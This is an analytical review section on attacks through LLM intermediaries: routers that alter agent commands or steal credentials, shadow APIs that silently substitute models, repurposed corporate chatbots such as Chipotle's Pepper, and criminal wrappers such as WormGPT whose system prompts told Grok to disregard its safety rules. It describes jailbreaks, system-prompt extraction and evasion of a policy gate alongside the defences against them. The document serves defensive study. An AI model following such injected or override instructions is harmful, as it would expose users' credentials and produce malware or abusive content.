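The gate's results come from 1,000 harmless commands and 500 examples of each attack. Its false alarms were all downloads from legitimate mirror sites missing from the list. Crosley points out that the study describes the gate inconsistently. In one passage it checks only domains, but the version that scored 100% also checked package names. A gate without the package list would probably miss the lookalike library, because the router would still install it from the usual repository.

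The gate's perfect score also depended on the attacker not knowing about it. In another test, the simulated attacker knew the rules and wrote harmful commands that complied with them, and all of these got past the gate. Several prompt injection detectors failed similarly once attackers adapted to them. Liu and colleagues still consider the gate the strongest control a customer can use immediately, but only as a coarse filter for obvious attacks.

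Anomaly screening has the same difficulty as the models that judged steered replies, because altered commands are likely to be rare. Suppose a router alters one command in 1,000, and the screening catches 89% of altered commands and wrongly flags 6.7% of the others. The share of flags that are correct is then

(0.89 × 0.001) / (0.89 × 0.001 + 0.067 × 0.999) ≈ 0.013

or about one in 76. In 100,000 commands, the screening would catch 89 of the 100 altered ones and raise 6,693 false alarms. A programmer who had to check 75 harmless commands for each harmful one would probably soon stop checking them with care.

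A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the screening caught 43.5% of altered commands and almost none of the altered package names. On the same assumption of one altered command in 1,000, about one flag in 24 would be correct. The policy gate would do better, as about one block in 11 would be correct, provided the attacker did not know about the gate. All of these figures depend on the assumed rate, and a customer of an honest router would get only false alarms.

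The detection rates may not hold in real use, because the researchers generated the test commands with scripts. A programmer's ordinary commands could trigger more false alarms than the scripted ones did, and a real attacker's commands could be harder to detect.

After an attack, investigators can use the log to identify which sessions went through a particular router and which credentials they exposed, but the log does not prevent attacks. Each entry takes up only about 1.26 kilobytes. The log also needs protection, because an unredacted one would contain another copy of every secret in the traffic.

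### What a provider's signature would prove

None of these controls can establish whether a command is the one the model produced, so Liu and colleagues propose that providers sign their responses. The provider would compute a signature from the response and a private key that only it holds. The customer's software would check the signature with a matching public key before running anything. If a router had changed a signed part of the response, the check would fail. Email providers already use a similar system, DKIM, to show that a message came from the domain it names.

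The proposed signature would cover the name of the model, the tool, its arguments, the reason the model stopped, and a *nonce* (a new value that the customer's software generates for each request). The nonce stops a router from passing off an old signed response as the answer to a new request. Because the signature covers the model's name, it could also expose a reseller that had swapped the model.

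A valid signature would prove that the holder of the provider's key had signed those details, but not that the command was safe or sensible. The proposed list leaves out the customer's request and the ordinary text of the answer. A router could change the request and receive a validly signed response to the altered version, or change a delivery date in the text without invalidating the signature. A signature covering the full request and response would make both changes detectable.

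It would also make some legitimate services harder to run. OpenRouter tells customers when a plugin has altered a request or response, for example to compress a long conversation or repair a badly formatted answer. Such changes would invalidate a signature on the full text. The customer's software would need both the original and altered responses, or a signed record of what the router had changed.

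Signatures would not protect secrets. An AWS key in a prompt reaches the router before the provider has a response to sign, and a router that copies the key can still pass on both the request and the signed response unchanged. Protecting the key would require hiding the request from the router. *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, separately asks OpenAI to let customers encrypt their prompts so that only OpenAI could read them. Until something like this exists, customers have to keep valuable credentials out of prompts, files and tool results that pass through a router.

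In April 2026, Liu and colleagues found no major provider that signed its tool calls. *AIRP Provenance Seal and Register* (Flores, 2026), a draft internet standard from August, still describes model responses as text whose origin the recipient cannot establish. Crosley's article, revised in October, is the latest evidence on the major providers, and it also treats signing as something they have not yet introduced.

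At least one small provider, EigenLabs, does sign its responses. According to its *Verify Signature*, the signature on every EigenAI response covers the model's name, the prompt and the output, which is more than the router study proposed. EigenLabs presents a valid signature as proof that the model is authentic, but the signature proves only that EigenLabs named that model as the source.

### Routers that cannot read their own traffic

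Xie and colleagues developed AEGIS, a router that protects secrets as well as answers without the provider's cooperation. The customer's encrypted connection ends inside an *enclave*, a part of the processor that the computer's owner cannot read or change. Code in the enclave forwards the messages unaltered, while the operator's ordinary software handles accounts and billing and has no access to the text.

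Before sending a request, the customer's software checks which code the enclave is running. The hardware produces a signed fingerprint of the code, and the software sends the request only if the fingerprint matches that of a version someone has inspected.

Xie and colleagues tried four attacks: altered commands, altered package names, conditional injection and secret theft. All four worked on an ordinary router and none worked on AEGIS, which added about six milliseconds to each request. Its message-handling code is only 851 lines long, which makes it practical to inspect. In a small trial, the researchers planted ten violations of the design's security rules in the code and asked two coding agents to find them. One found all ten and the other found eight, so a customer who relied on one agent could still miss a serious flaw.

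The operator of an AEGIS router can still see the length and timing of messages, and chooses which account handles each request. The design also assumes that the provider is honest and that nobody can extract data from the enclave by physical means or by measuring the processor's activity. Phala, which runs a gateway on similar hardware, issues signed receipts tied to the request and response. According to its documentation, customers need to check the signature, the gateway's credentials and the fingerprints of both messages before treating a receipt marked "verified" as proof.

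Dishonest operators will not install such a system voluntarily. *Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems* argues that detection alone cannot solve the problem, and that defences need to benefit users, routers and providers at each stage of adoption. Xie and colleagues suggest that organisations could refuse routers that do not provide the proof, which would give honest operators a commercial reason to offer it. People who choose a router because it is free or cheap may be the least likely to insist on the proof, and most of the malicious routers in the 2026 study were free.

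## Audits of resellers that may serve a different model

A router can pass on every command unchanged and still cheat its customers by sending their requests to a cheaper model than the one they pay for. Liu and colleagues did not count this substitution in their study of malicious routers. Customers can hardly detect it, because the answer arrives in the usual format under the expected model's name.

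In *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues looked for this kind of substitution in shadow APIs. They counted a service as a shadow API only if it sold indirect access to frontier models on its own credentials, bypassed the official provider's regional restrictions, and did not publicly document where it sent requests. This definition excludes OpenRouter, which discloses its routing, and cloud platforms such as Microsoft's Azure. Shadow APIs attract people who find official access too expensive or live in places where it is unavailable, such as China, Russia and Iran.

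### Seventeen services in 187 papers

The researchers found the services through code published with academic papers. They started with 2,113 papers with public code from the 2024 ICLR and ACL conferences. Of these, 92 used LLM APIs, and 21 of the 92 used a shadow API. The researchers searched GitHub for the addresses of those shadow APIs, collected any new shadow API addresses from the projects they found, and repeated the search until nothing new appeared. By December 2025 they had traced 17 services through 187 papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed.

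The figure of 21 in 92 suggests the practice was common among researchers at these conferences. The 187 papers cannot be used to estimate a rate, because the search for them deliberately followed shadow API addresses. Fifteen of the 17 services belonged to individuals with no verifiable identity, and four services had closed by the time the study appeared.

Zhang and colleagues audited three of 17 services in depth, which they call A, E and H. They chose services that were popular, open to the public and sold models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. They audited eight models at each service, for a total of 24 endpoints. Service E drew on more than 54 suppliers and labelled some of its offers as degraded or reverse-engineered. The researchers bought only offers labelled as official, so their results for E may be better than a typical customer's. The findings do not extend to the other 14 services.

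### Medical answers and safety scores

Between September and December 2025, the researchers sent the same questions to the official and shadow APIs, three times each. The largest gap was for Gemini 2.5 Flash on MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions. The official API answered 83.82% correctly, while the three shadow APIs averaged 36.95%. On a legal test of the same model, the shadow APIs scored 40 to 43 points below the official one. Gaps were usually smaller elsewhere. On mathematics and science questions, shadow API E averaged 2.64 points below the official APIs, and shadow API A averaged 9.81 below.

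In tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash, each of the three services and the official API were both right or both wrong on 49.57% to 49.65% of medical questions. Such similar rates suggest a common cause, such as a shared supplier or a setting that all three services handled the same way, but accuracy figures are not enough to identify it.

The researchers also sent harmful requests using four published jailbreak methods, and had another model score how harmful each reply was, from 0 to 1. With one method, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 through the official API and about 0.67 through the shadow APIs. A researcher who relied on a shadow API would have underestimated how easily people could jailbreak the official model. Some scores were higher through a shadow API. GPT-5 mini scored 0.02 officially and 0.04 at A, but both scores are close to zero, so this is much weaker evidence of a real difference.

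### How fingerprinting identifies a model

Asking a model its name is an unreliable check. Some models give the name of another model whose output they learned from, and a system prompt can supply a false name. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues instructed three other models to identify as Llama, which made name-based checks much less accurate.

Zhang and colleagues instead used a fingerprinting method from *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024). It relies on eight questions that each model answers in much the same way every time, but that different models tend to answer differently. Software turns each question and answer into a list of numbers, and a small neural network combines these lists into a single *signature*. In training, the network learns to produce similar signatures for the same model, even under different system prompts and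 settings, and different signatures for different models.

To check an endpoint, the auditor asks it the eight questions, computes the signature and finds the closest match in a library of known models. A version of the method that chose among 42 known models was right more than 95% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues extended the library to 60 models. At 11 of the 24 endpoints, the closest signature belonged to a different model from the one being sold. Three more endpoints matched the right model, but their distance from its signature was over 1.25 times that of the official API. The table lists all 11 failures.

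| Model on sale | Service | Closest signature | How the matched model differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | A, E | GLM-4-9B | Small open-weight model |
| GPT-4o mini | H | Qwen2.5-7B | Small open-weight model |
| DeepSeek-Chat | H | Gemma 2 9B | Small open-weight model |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | A, H | DeepSeek-Chat | Does not reason before answering |
| DeepSeek-Chat | A | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | Older version |
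| Gemini 2.0 Flash | A, E | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Newer, with a higher official price |
| GPT-4o mini | A | GPT-4o | Larger, with a higher official price |
| GPT-5 mini | H | GPT-5 | Larger, with a higher official price |

Four of the 11 endpoints matched a model with a higher official price than the one advertised. Service A charged about seven times the official price for Gemini 2.0 Flash, so it could have supplied the newer model at a profit. Saving money is an unlikely explanation for the other three cases, and the method may have confused closely related models.

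The matches with GLM-4-9B are also uncertain, because the method always picks the closest signature in its library, even if the real model is not there. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the supposed GPT-5 at A and E scored only 2.22 to 7.78 points below the official one. A model as small as GLM-4-9B should fall further behind. These endpoints may have served a model missing from the library, or a mixture of models.

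The researchers built six endpoints with known models to measure fingerprinting's error rates. It wrongly flagged 3% of checks on endpoints that served the advertised model and missed 5% of substitutions. At a 3% false-positive rate, 24 endpoints serving the advertised model would produce fewer than one failure on average, so false positives are unlikely to explain all 11 failures. But the library included every model in this trial, and it may not include every model that real resellers use.

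### How auditors compare samples of answers

Other tests try to establish only whether two sets of answers could have come from the same source. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin send the same prompts to a trusted copy of the model and to the suspect API, several times each. They then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, counting the positions at which the two have the same character or token. The distance between the two sets is

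D = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)]

where p and p′ are trusted answers, q and q′ are suspect answers, k is the number of matching positions and E is an average over pairs. Suppose two trusted answers match in 20 positions on average, and so do two suspect answers, but a trusted and a suspect answer match in only 14. Then D is 20 + 20 − 28, or 12. If both sets came from the same source, D would be close to zero.

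The auditor still has to rule out chance. One way is to pool all the answers, split them at random into two new sets and recalculate D, perhaps 1,000 times. If only ten of the random splits produce a distance at least as large as the original, the *p-value* is about 0.01, and the auditor can be fairly confident that the sources differ.

In simulations with about ten answers per prompt, the test detected several kinds of altered model at a median rate of 77.4%. When Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, it found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Zhang and colleagues used the same test on the shadow APIs and found a difference in 40 of 66 comparisons (19 of 22 at A, 14 of 22 at H and 7 of 22 at E). On their six known endpoints, the test missed 18.67% of substitutions, far more than fingerprinting did.

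A difference in output does not show which model produced the answers, and it can have an innocent cause. Providers often use *quantization*, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) tested 15 pairs of providers that offered the same model and found differences between the providers in 14 pairs. They attribute this to quantization and differences in low-level software. Quantization can also go undetected. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell individual answers by quantized models from those by the originals, but they were right only about half the time, no better than guessing.

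### Different behaviour, substitution and intent

Zhang and colleagues take a gap in accuracy, safety or wording to show only that an endpoint does not reproduce the official API on that measure. They treat a fingerprint that matches another specific model as evidence of substitution but not proof. When a service sells one model and its fingerprint matches another, they call this a "deceptive model claim", but they do not infer that the seller meant to deceive. A reseller with dozens of suppliers could itself have been deceived by one of them.

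The model sold as Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the real model's signature at all three services, though less closely at A, so its accuracy gap in the medical results, the largest in the audit, is not good evidence of a different model. The researchers suggest that the sellers may have reduced or disabled the model's reasoning to save money. But the output comparison showed no difference at any of the three services in its answers to AIME, where reduced reasoning should be especially harmful. A cut-off prompt or a wrong setting could also have caused the gap.

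Separate evidence suggests that the problem extends beyond these three services. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, audited ten commercial gateways and found silent model substitutions, lost conversation history and charges that differed from published prices. Among Zhang and colleagues' 24 endpoints, a higher price did not predict a smaller loss of accuracy, though this is a small sample for ruling out a relationship.

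### Why a service can pass once and cheat later

A passed test applies only to the requests in that test. The seller can change suppliers the next day, or recognise familiar test questions and send only those to the genuine model. It can also substitute a cheaper model for just some of the requests, which Zhang, Zhang and Qin call *dilution* and write as

Q = (1 − ε)P + εR

where P is the distribution of the official model's answers, R that of the cheaper model's, Q the mixture the customer receives and ε the share of requests that go to the cheaper model. If ε is 10%, all eight fingerprinting questions will reach the genuine model about 43% of the time (0.9⁸). In Cai and colleagues' experiments, output comparison did no better than chance when 20% of answers came from a substitute.

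Newer tests are better at detecting dilution. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, use a copy of the advertised model to calculate how improbable each of the API's answers is. A provider's ordinary settings, such as randomness, tend to shift all the scores together, while a substitute model produces a few answers that stand out. The test corrects for the overall shift and counts the remaining outliers.

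With 200 requests, 10% of them answered by a substitute model, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Two older tests, including one by Gao and colleagues, detected none in the settings where the researchers compared them. The false alarm rate stayed below 7% on each of 26 endpoints that appeared to serve the advertised model. However, the auditor needs the model's weights, so customers cannot use this test on GPT-5 or Gemini. The test also missed one earlier version of the advertised model almost every time when the answers were long.

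Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to use official APIs where they can. Those who cannot should follow a checklist:

- Before the study, record the endpoint's address, the advertised model version, the date and the price. Check the fingerprint, compare outputs, run a benchmark in at least three sessions and verify the seller's legal identity.
- During the study, repeat some fingerprinting questions daily or every few thousand requests.
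- Afterwards, publish the raw answers, request records and test results. If the endpoint failed a check, do not present its answers as the advertised model's.

Repeated checks shorten the time a change of supplier can go unnoticed, but they would not stop a seller who recognises the fingerprinting questions, which are public.

### Hardware that attests to the model

Cai and colleagues consider trusted hardware the most robust solution. The model itself runs inside the same kind of protected enclave that Xie and colleagues use for their router. The customer again checks a signed document that identifies what the enclave has loaded, a procedure called *remote attestation*. The document includes an identifying code called a *measurement*. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that this code can cover data as well as software. If it covers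 the model's weights, replacing the model changes the code.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes how the signed document can also include a hash, or digital fingerprint, of a particular input and output. Each answer then has its own proof, so the customer does not have to rely on an earlier test.

The hardware protection need not slow a busy service much. When Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on an Nvidia H100, the protection reduced output by 15.38% with one request at a time, but by only 2.88% with 64 simultaneous requests.

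The larger obstacle is adoption. *Beyond Training* (September 2026) reports that Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock do not offer this protection through their model APIs, and that Anthropic and OpenAI do not document it. Customers would also need a trustworthy reference measurement. Anyone can compute one for an open-weight model if the serving software is public, but for a closed model, customers would have to trust the provider's figure. Having the provider sign each response, as proposed for routers, would be simpler but would prove only which model the provider named. Shadow APIs are unlikely to volunteer either kind of proof because they keep their suppliers secret.

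### The right model under a hidden system prompt

A reseller can also serve the genuine model but add its own system prompt, for example to recommend a sponsor's products, and each kind of check can miss this.

| Check | What it misses |
|---|---|
| Fingerprinting | Most hidden prompts, because its training teaches it to recognise a model despite them |
| Output comparison | Prompts that do not change the answers to the auditor's questions |
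| Accuracy benchmarks | Prompts that do not affect the score |
| Hardware attestation | Prompts outside the software and data that the signed document covers |

Pasquini and colleagues trained their method on 60 different system prompts so that it would identify the model whatever instructions an application added. This makes the method good at detecting a substituted model, but poorly suited to revealing a hidden prompt.

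Comparing outputs can detect some hidden prompts, but an auditor may mistake them for a different model. One endpoint in Mei and colleagues' study added a system prompt, which was disclosed in its documentation, and their test flagged the endpoint in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with longer ones. But a prompt that took effect only when customers asked about flights could leave the answers to general test questions almost unchanged.

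Attestation shows which code is running but, as Xie and colleagues point out, not that the code is harmless. *Proof-of-Guardrail* describes a scheme in which a program can take a secret input as well as a public one, and the signed hash covers only the public input and the output. A reseller could supply its system prompt as the secret input. Customers could inspect the public code and refuse programs that accept secret inputs, but this would also rule out honest operators who want to keep their prompts private. As a compromise, a separate signed hash of the system prompt could show customers when the prompt had changed without revealing its contents.

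## Surveys and case reports of repurposed applications

Resellers such as the shadow APIs seldom disclose where they get their access. One possible source is the free use that companies offer through chatbots and coding assistants. In their November 2026 study of freeloading, Hou and colleagues searched public code for software that turns such products into general-purpose APIs. Of the 513 projects they found, 93.0% had begun that year.

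### Free chatbots as a source of computing

The researchers define freeloading by three conditions. A project E freeloads on a service P if

LSF(E) ⟺ FreeAccess(E, P, c) ∧ Expose(E, a) ∧ Repackage(E, P, c, a)

where c is one of the service's own channels, such as its website, and a is the address where the project accepts requests. The project must get free use of the model through that channel, offer an API of its own, and connect the two, so that a request to its API produces a request to the service and the answer comes back. Projects that rely only on paid subscriptions, official developer APIs or models on the user's own computer do not count.

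Hou and colleagues also require in their written definition that the project break the service's conditions, but the formula leaves this out. They could read the terms of 62 of the 64 services the projects used. Of these, 58 explicitly prohibit at least one practice involved in freeloading, so a project that uses one of the other four may not clearly break any rule. The table includes restrictions that apply only in some circumstances, such as a ban on commercial resale.

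| Practice | Services that restrict it, out of 62 |
|---|---|
| Sending requests with scripts or unofficial software | 57 |
| Passing the service on to other people or programs | 50 |
| Getting around usage limits | 49 |
| Sharing an account | 48 |
| Using several accounts or claiming free offers repeatedly | 35 |

To find the projects, the researchers screened 5,032 code repositories on GitHub, partly with a coding agent that traced where each program sent its requests. They then checked all 510 repositories that passed the screening, and rejected three of them. They also checked a random sample of 100 excluded repositories and found two that should have passed. At that rate, the screening would have missed about 90 projects. The search could not find private code.

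Just over half the projects use at least one of four general chatbots, from DeepSeek, Google, Alibaba and OpenAI. Most of the other services are also chatbots or coding assistants that already answer a wide range of questions, so these projects redirect the provider's computing without having to override instructions that limit the model to a narrower task. Chipotle's customer-service assistant is unusual among the listed services because it has a narrow purpose.

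The number of projects is a poor guide to the number of users. The median project had one star, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark, while ten projects had 89.0% of all the stars. Hou and colleagues followed 199 projects for three full months after the month in which they appeared, and 110 had no code changes in that time. They studied the software without measuring its traffic, so they can show that people build these tools but not how much computing the tools use.

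### The reports about Chipotle and Amazon

In March 2026, social media posts appeared to show Chipotle's assistant, Pepper, answering programming questions. CX Foundation's *Chipotle’s Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) traces the story to a LinkedIn post by the head of Docket, which sells tools for testing such assistants. The article also reports that Chipotle had since fixed the problem.

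The Chipotle post may not have been genuine. V8 Global's *The McDonald's AI Story Was Fake* reports that someone had confirmed the Chipotle image as Photoshopped, and that *Fast Company* had investigated a similar McDonald's story and found it unsupported. This account is second-hand, though, and its dates are confused. It places the McDonald's story in late 2024 and the Chipotle one a month earlier, well over a year before the posts that CX Foundation describes.

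What happened next is better documented. According to Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?*, one developer worked out how Pepper's chat window communicated with its server, and another connected it to a coding program. This became the Chipotle project that Hou and colleagues cite. Its code was public, and they include Pepper among the services for which they traced a working design from request to answer. However, their evidence is the code, which can remain available after the access it relied on is gone. Gizmodo reports that Chipotle quickly changed its product to block this use.

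Neither Gizmodo nor CX Foundation quotes a statement from Chipotle, so the reported fix is based on the journalists' accounts. Gizmodo also says Pepper ran on Amelia, an older kind of automated conversation system, but does not explain how such a system could write Python. It is well established that the project existed, but not how well or how long it worked.

The Amazon case is weaker. On 6 March 2026, a user posted an exchange in which Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, answered a technical question about processing sensor data for robots. The user presented this as a way to get Anthropic's Claude for free. Tom's Hardware tried it for *Amazon's Rufus AI shopping assistant can be easily jailbroken* and got Rufus to explain the difference between two families of computer processor. Rufus then broke off partway through an answer about the AI industry, and the reporters' other attempts failed.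 CX Foundation later published another example of Rufus going off topic, which came from an industry analyst.

So reporters confirmed that Rufus sometimes went off topic, but not that anyone could rely on it for programming. Amazon says its shopping assistant chooses among several models, including Claude Sonnet and its own Nova. This makes the claim about Claude plausible, but does not show which model answered that question. Neither article includes a response from Amazon. According to MEXC, the company has since replaced Rufus with another assistant.

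### Who pays for diverted computing

Whoever holds the account with the model's provider pays for diverted computing. A model company pays for its own free chatbot, while a restaurant that rents a model pays for every answer, including those unrelated to its business. Unit 42, a security research group, reports a growing number of cases in which criminals used stolen API keys, causing developers very large losses. Thieves also take the tokens that keep people signed in. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* describes sellers who openly advertise such tokens for AI services.

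No public figure exists for Chipotle's losses. CX Foundation thought the company had risked spending significant sums, but a law professor whom Gizmodo interviewed thought the activity had not meaningfully affected its costs.

Vercel, a web-hosting company, has published figures for an attack on its documentation assistant. On 12 April 2026, traffic rose to about ten times its normal level, peaking at 1,300 requests a minute. Vercel estimates that this rate would have cost over $10,000 a day, which works out to about half a cent per request. The attackers sent hundreds of thousands of requests over two days. At that price, answering all of them would have cost about $1,000 to $5,000, but Vercel blocked many. Vercel estimates that a single prompt to an agent on a more expensive model can cost $2, so the same number of requests to such an agent could cost far more.

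People who repurpose companies' chatbots may face few legal consequences. Lawyers told Gizmodo that the Chipotle project was unlikely to break the main US law against computer hacking, because Chipotle's chatbot, Pepper, was free and open to the public. One compared it to taking too many free samples in a shop. Chipotle could have sued over its terms of use, but would have had trouble quantifying the damage. A law professor saw more risk in the developer's published invitation to repurpose other companies' chatbots, because it could be evidence of intent.

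### Logins, usage limits and scope checks

A login requirement lets an operator count each person's use, and a limit then caps what one account can cost. Both are much less effective when an attacker has many accounts. Hou and colleagues traced 1,588 routes from a project's API to a service and found software for choosing or switching between accounts on 304 of them (19.1%). If each free account allows 50 questions a day, a proxy with 100 accounts can send 5,000 without exceeding any individual limit. Some services also answer visitors who have not signed in, which leaves no account to limit.

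Limiting requests from each IP address has the same weakness. The attackers who targeted Vercel sent their requests through many home internet connections, so no single address stood out.

Vercel argues that operators should check every request instead of every session. If an attacker spends $1 to get past a login check and the session then answers 10,000 requests, the check adds only a hundredth of a cent to the cost of each request, far less than the half cent each answer is worth. If the attacker had to spend even one cent on every request, stealing the answers would cost more than they were worth.

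The argument is sound but limited, and Vercel sells the product it recommends for these checks. Vercel reports that the product blocked over 10,000 requests in the first few minutes of the attack and that traffic returned to normal within a day. This evidence comes from one attack on one company, and the attackers may have adapted since. On 195 of the routes that Hou and colleagues traced, the software already had some way of dealing with a service's access challenges.

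Hou and colleagues recommend that providers take similar measures. They suggest that services confirm a user is entitled to free access when the request reaches the model, restrict the reuse of login credentials, and watch for accounts that use up their allowances in a coordinated way. They also want terms of service to address freeloading directly. They did not test how well these measures would work. After the study, they reported all 513 projects to GitHub, which had already put warnings about malicious content on two of them.

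None of these controls would stop a customer who types programming questions into a restaurant's chat window by hand. Stopping that requires a check on the subject of the conversation. An analyst quoted by CX Foundation advises companies to enforce the chatbot's scope in the product itself, not just in the prompt, so that it refuses or redirects anything unrelated to topics like orders and store information. Enforcing scope is easier for a restaurant than for a shop that sells almost everything. A reader of the Tom's Hardware article pointed out that comparing two types of processor is a reasonable question for a shopping assistant, so even the reporters' one clear success may have been within Rufus's intended scope.

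### Chatbots sold to criminals

In the cases so far, outsiders took computing from an operator. Other cases involve operators who are the attackers and sell wrappers advertised for writing malware or fraudulent emails. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of this trade. Its data are from 2023, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

The researchers went through 13,353 listings on nine underground markets and forums and found 14 services, plus 198 free applications on Poe and FlowGPT, two public sites where anyone can publish a chatbot with custom instructions. They counted an application if it gave usable output to a harmful request at least once in three tries, which is a low threshold. Many of the 212 services and applications were ordinary commercial models with a prompt meant to get past the provider's safety rules. Others used "uncensored" open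 models, which lack such rules.

The researchers obtained nine of the 14 services. Three other sellers took their payment and never provided access, and buyers on the forums complained of similar treatment. One of those three sold WormGPT, the best known of the services. The team traced 84 payments to it, worth $28,325, made between 20 July and 12 September 2023. According to a later report by the security company Cato Networks, its creators had announced its closure on 8 August, so payments were still arriving five weeks afterwards. Sellers who cheat criminals have little reason to fear a formal complaint, so although the payments are good evidence of demand, they do not show how many customers received a working product.

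These businesses also depended on the companies whose models they misused. By March 2024, only four of the nine services still worked. Three had stopped because OpenAI retired the models behind them, and two because their websites had closed.

### The later WormGPT services

Sellers kept using the name WormGPT after the original service ended. In *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral*, Simonovich (2025) examined two services advertised under that name in October 2024 and February 2025. Customers reached both through chatbots on the messaging app Telegram. Simonovich, a researcher at Cato Networks, gained access to both services, and each wrote a phishing email and a password-stealing program when he asked.

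He then got the chatbots to reveal their system prompts. One identified the model as Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and instructed it to disregard Grok's safety rules. A few days later the seller had changed the prompt and added instructions not to disclose it. Simonovich concluded that the service was a wrapper that sent requests to xAI's API. The other chatbot's prompt mentioned Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI, and the chatbot gave technical details that match Mixtral's design. Simonovich thought that its seller had probably fine-tuned the model on criminal material in addition to giving it a system prompt.

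Auditors of resellers do not rely on what a chatbot reveals about its model, but these sellers had little reason to falsely name another company's model in instructions that customers were never meant to see. The technical details about Mixtral are weaker evidence than they seem, because they are public and another model could have learned them in training. A fingerprinting test like those used on resellers would have been stronger evidence. xAI and Mistral did not reply to questions from CyberScoop, which published *Researchers say AI hacking tools sold online were powered by Grok, Mixtral*.

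Claims in such reports can seem more certain as others repeat them. CyberScoop attributes prices of €550 a year and up to €5,000 for a private installation to the new services, but Simonovich's report gives them for the original WormGPT of 2023. The OECD's incident database entry, *Mainstream AI Models Hijacked for Cybercrime via WormGPT Variants* (2025), classifies the case as one in which harm had already occurred. The entry relies on press coverage of Simonovich's work. That work showed that the chatbots could write harmful material but did not identify a victim. Several articles about one investigation are one piece of evidence, and counting database entries would not measure how common the practice is.

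### Uncensored open models

A seller who uses a commercial API can lose access when the provider closes the account. Running an open-weight model on the seller's own computer removes that risk, and if someone has already trained away the model's refusals, the seller does not need a jailbreak either. Such training changes the model's weights, unlike most of the repurposing described so far.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, looked for uncensored models on Hugging Face. Testing each of the site's hundreds of thousands of models would have taken too long, so they mapped how 17,104 models and their training data derived from one another. They labelled some of the models and datasets, then used software to infer which others lacked safeguards. The software identified 11,598. The team tested 84 of these, chosen at random, and all were uncensored.

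The researchers then looked for applications that used the models. They found 52 web applications built on uncensored models through directories of AI tools, and another 229 applications by searching GitHub. They also found 32 relevant listings on three underground forums, where experienced users explained to newcomers how to build cheap substitutes for services like WormGPT. Erotic role-play was a common use alongside hacking and malicious code, and some of the role-play involved child sexual abuse material.

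The download figures are a poor measure of criminal use. The most popular model on the list, with over 19 million downloads, is the original Mistral 7B, a general-purpose model that its maker released without moderation. Most people who downloaded it probably wanted it for ordinary purposes.

The study describes growing use of uncensored models, but it does not establish that criminals have moved to them from commercial APIs. The researchers looked only for open models, while the earlier Malla study included both open models and commercial APIs, so comparing the results cannot show whether the share of each has changed. Simonovich found one seller still using Grok's API in 2025, which suggests that the two methods coexist.

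### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

Providers can also sue the people behind a service. In December 2024, Microsoft filed suit in Virginia against ten unidentified people over the misuse of its Azure OpenAI service, through which companies rent OpenAI's models. A court order let Microsoft seize a website the group used. In February 2025, Microsoft named four of the defendants, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and described the operation of the group, which it calls Storm-2139, in *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*.

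According to Microsoft, members of the group collected customer credentials exposed publicly online and used them to enter the customers' accounts. They altered the services' capabilities and resold the access, with instructions for producing material that Microsoft prohibits, including nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft divides the members into creators, who developed the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them, often at several price levels; and users, who made the images.

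The case combines two abuses that the other reports mostly describe separately. The group ran a relay on stolen access, so Microsoft's customers risked being billed for its use, and it also worked around the safety rules, harming the people in the images. A defence against only one of these abuses would not have stopped the other. This account comes from Microsoft, which is suing the people it describes, and its claims about them are allegations. However, it has an advantage over the forum studies because Microsoft could examine activity on its own servers.

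### What app stores let through

Most people who publish a custom chatbot have no criminal purpose, but users usually cannot read the instructions that control it. In *On the (In)Security of LLM App Stores*, Hou, Zhao and Wang (2024) collected information on 786,036 applications from six stores, including OpenAI's GPT Store, Poe and FlowGPT, but could obtain instructions for only 57,317.

A small language model scored how well the instructions of 42,892 applications matched their public descriptions, and it gave 35.31% of them less than 0.6 out of 1. The most common reasons for a low score were differing details and information missing from the description, as one would expect from hobbyists who write a single line about their chatbot, so a low score does not by itself mean deception. A few applications were plainly deceptive. One presented itself as a very secure source of AI, but its instructions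 contained code for spreading computer viruses.

The researchers also report that 27.91% of the applications with available instructions had "malicious intent". They counted an application as malicious if a language model gave its instructions a high enough toxicity score and the instructions contained at least two words from a list of toxic terms. That list includes "love", "power" and "fight". Most of the flagged material was sexual, violent or profane, and much of it was probably role-play that users had chosen knowingly.

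The overall percentage also depends heavily on one store.

| Store | Applications with available instructions | Share flagged as malicious |
|---|---|---|
| FlowGPT | 24,983 | 54.28% |
| GPT Store | 22,961 | 3.19% |
| Poe | 6,063 | 20.32% |
| Character.AI | 1,819 | 25.78% |
| Coze | 1,491 | 0.00% |

FlowGPT supplied about 85% of the flagged applications. The figure for Character.AI is inflated because the researchers found its applications by searching for words from their list of toxic words. The sixth store, Cici, made no instructions available.

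The researchers also ran a stricter test, which is more informative about crime. They took applications that either method had flagged, narrowed them down by keyword, and sent them ordinary requests for content such as malicious software, phishing emails and disinformation. They found 616 that could effectively produce at least one of these. However, they did not report how the underlying models would have responded to the same requests without added instructions. Some of the 616 may also have been well-meant tools, such as cybersecurity tutors, that the researchers could turn to harmful use.

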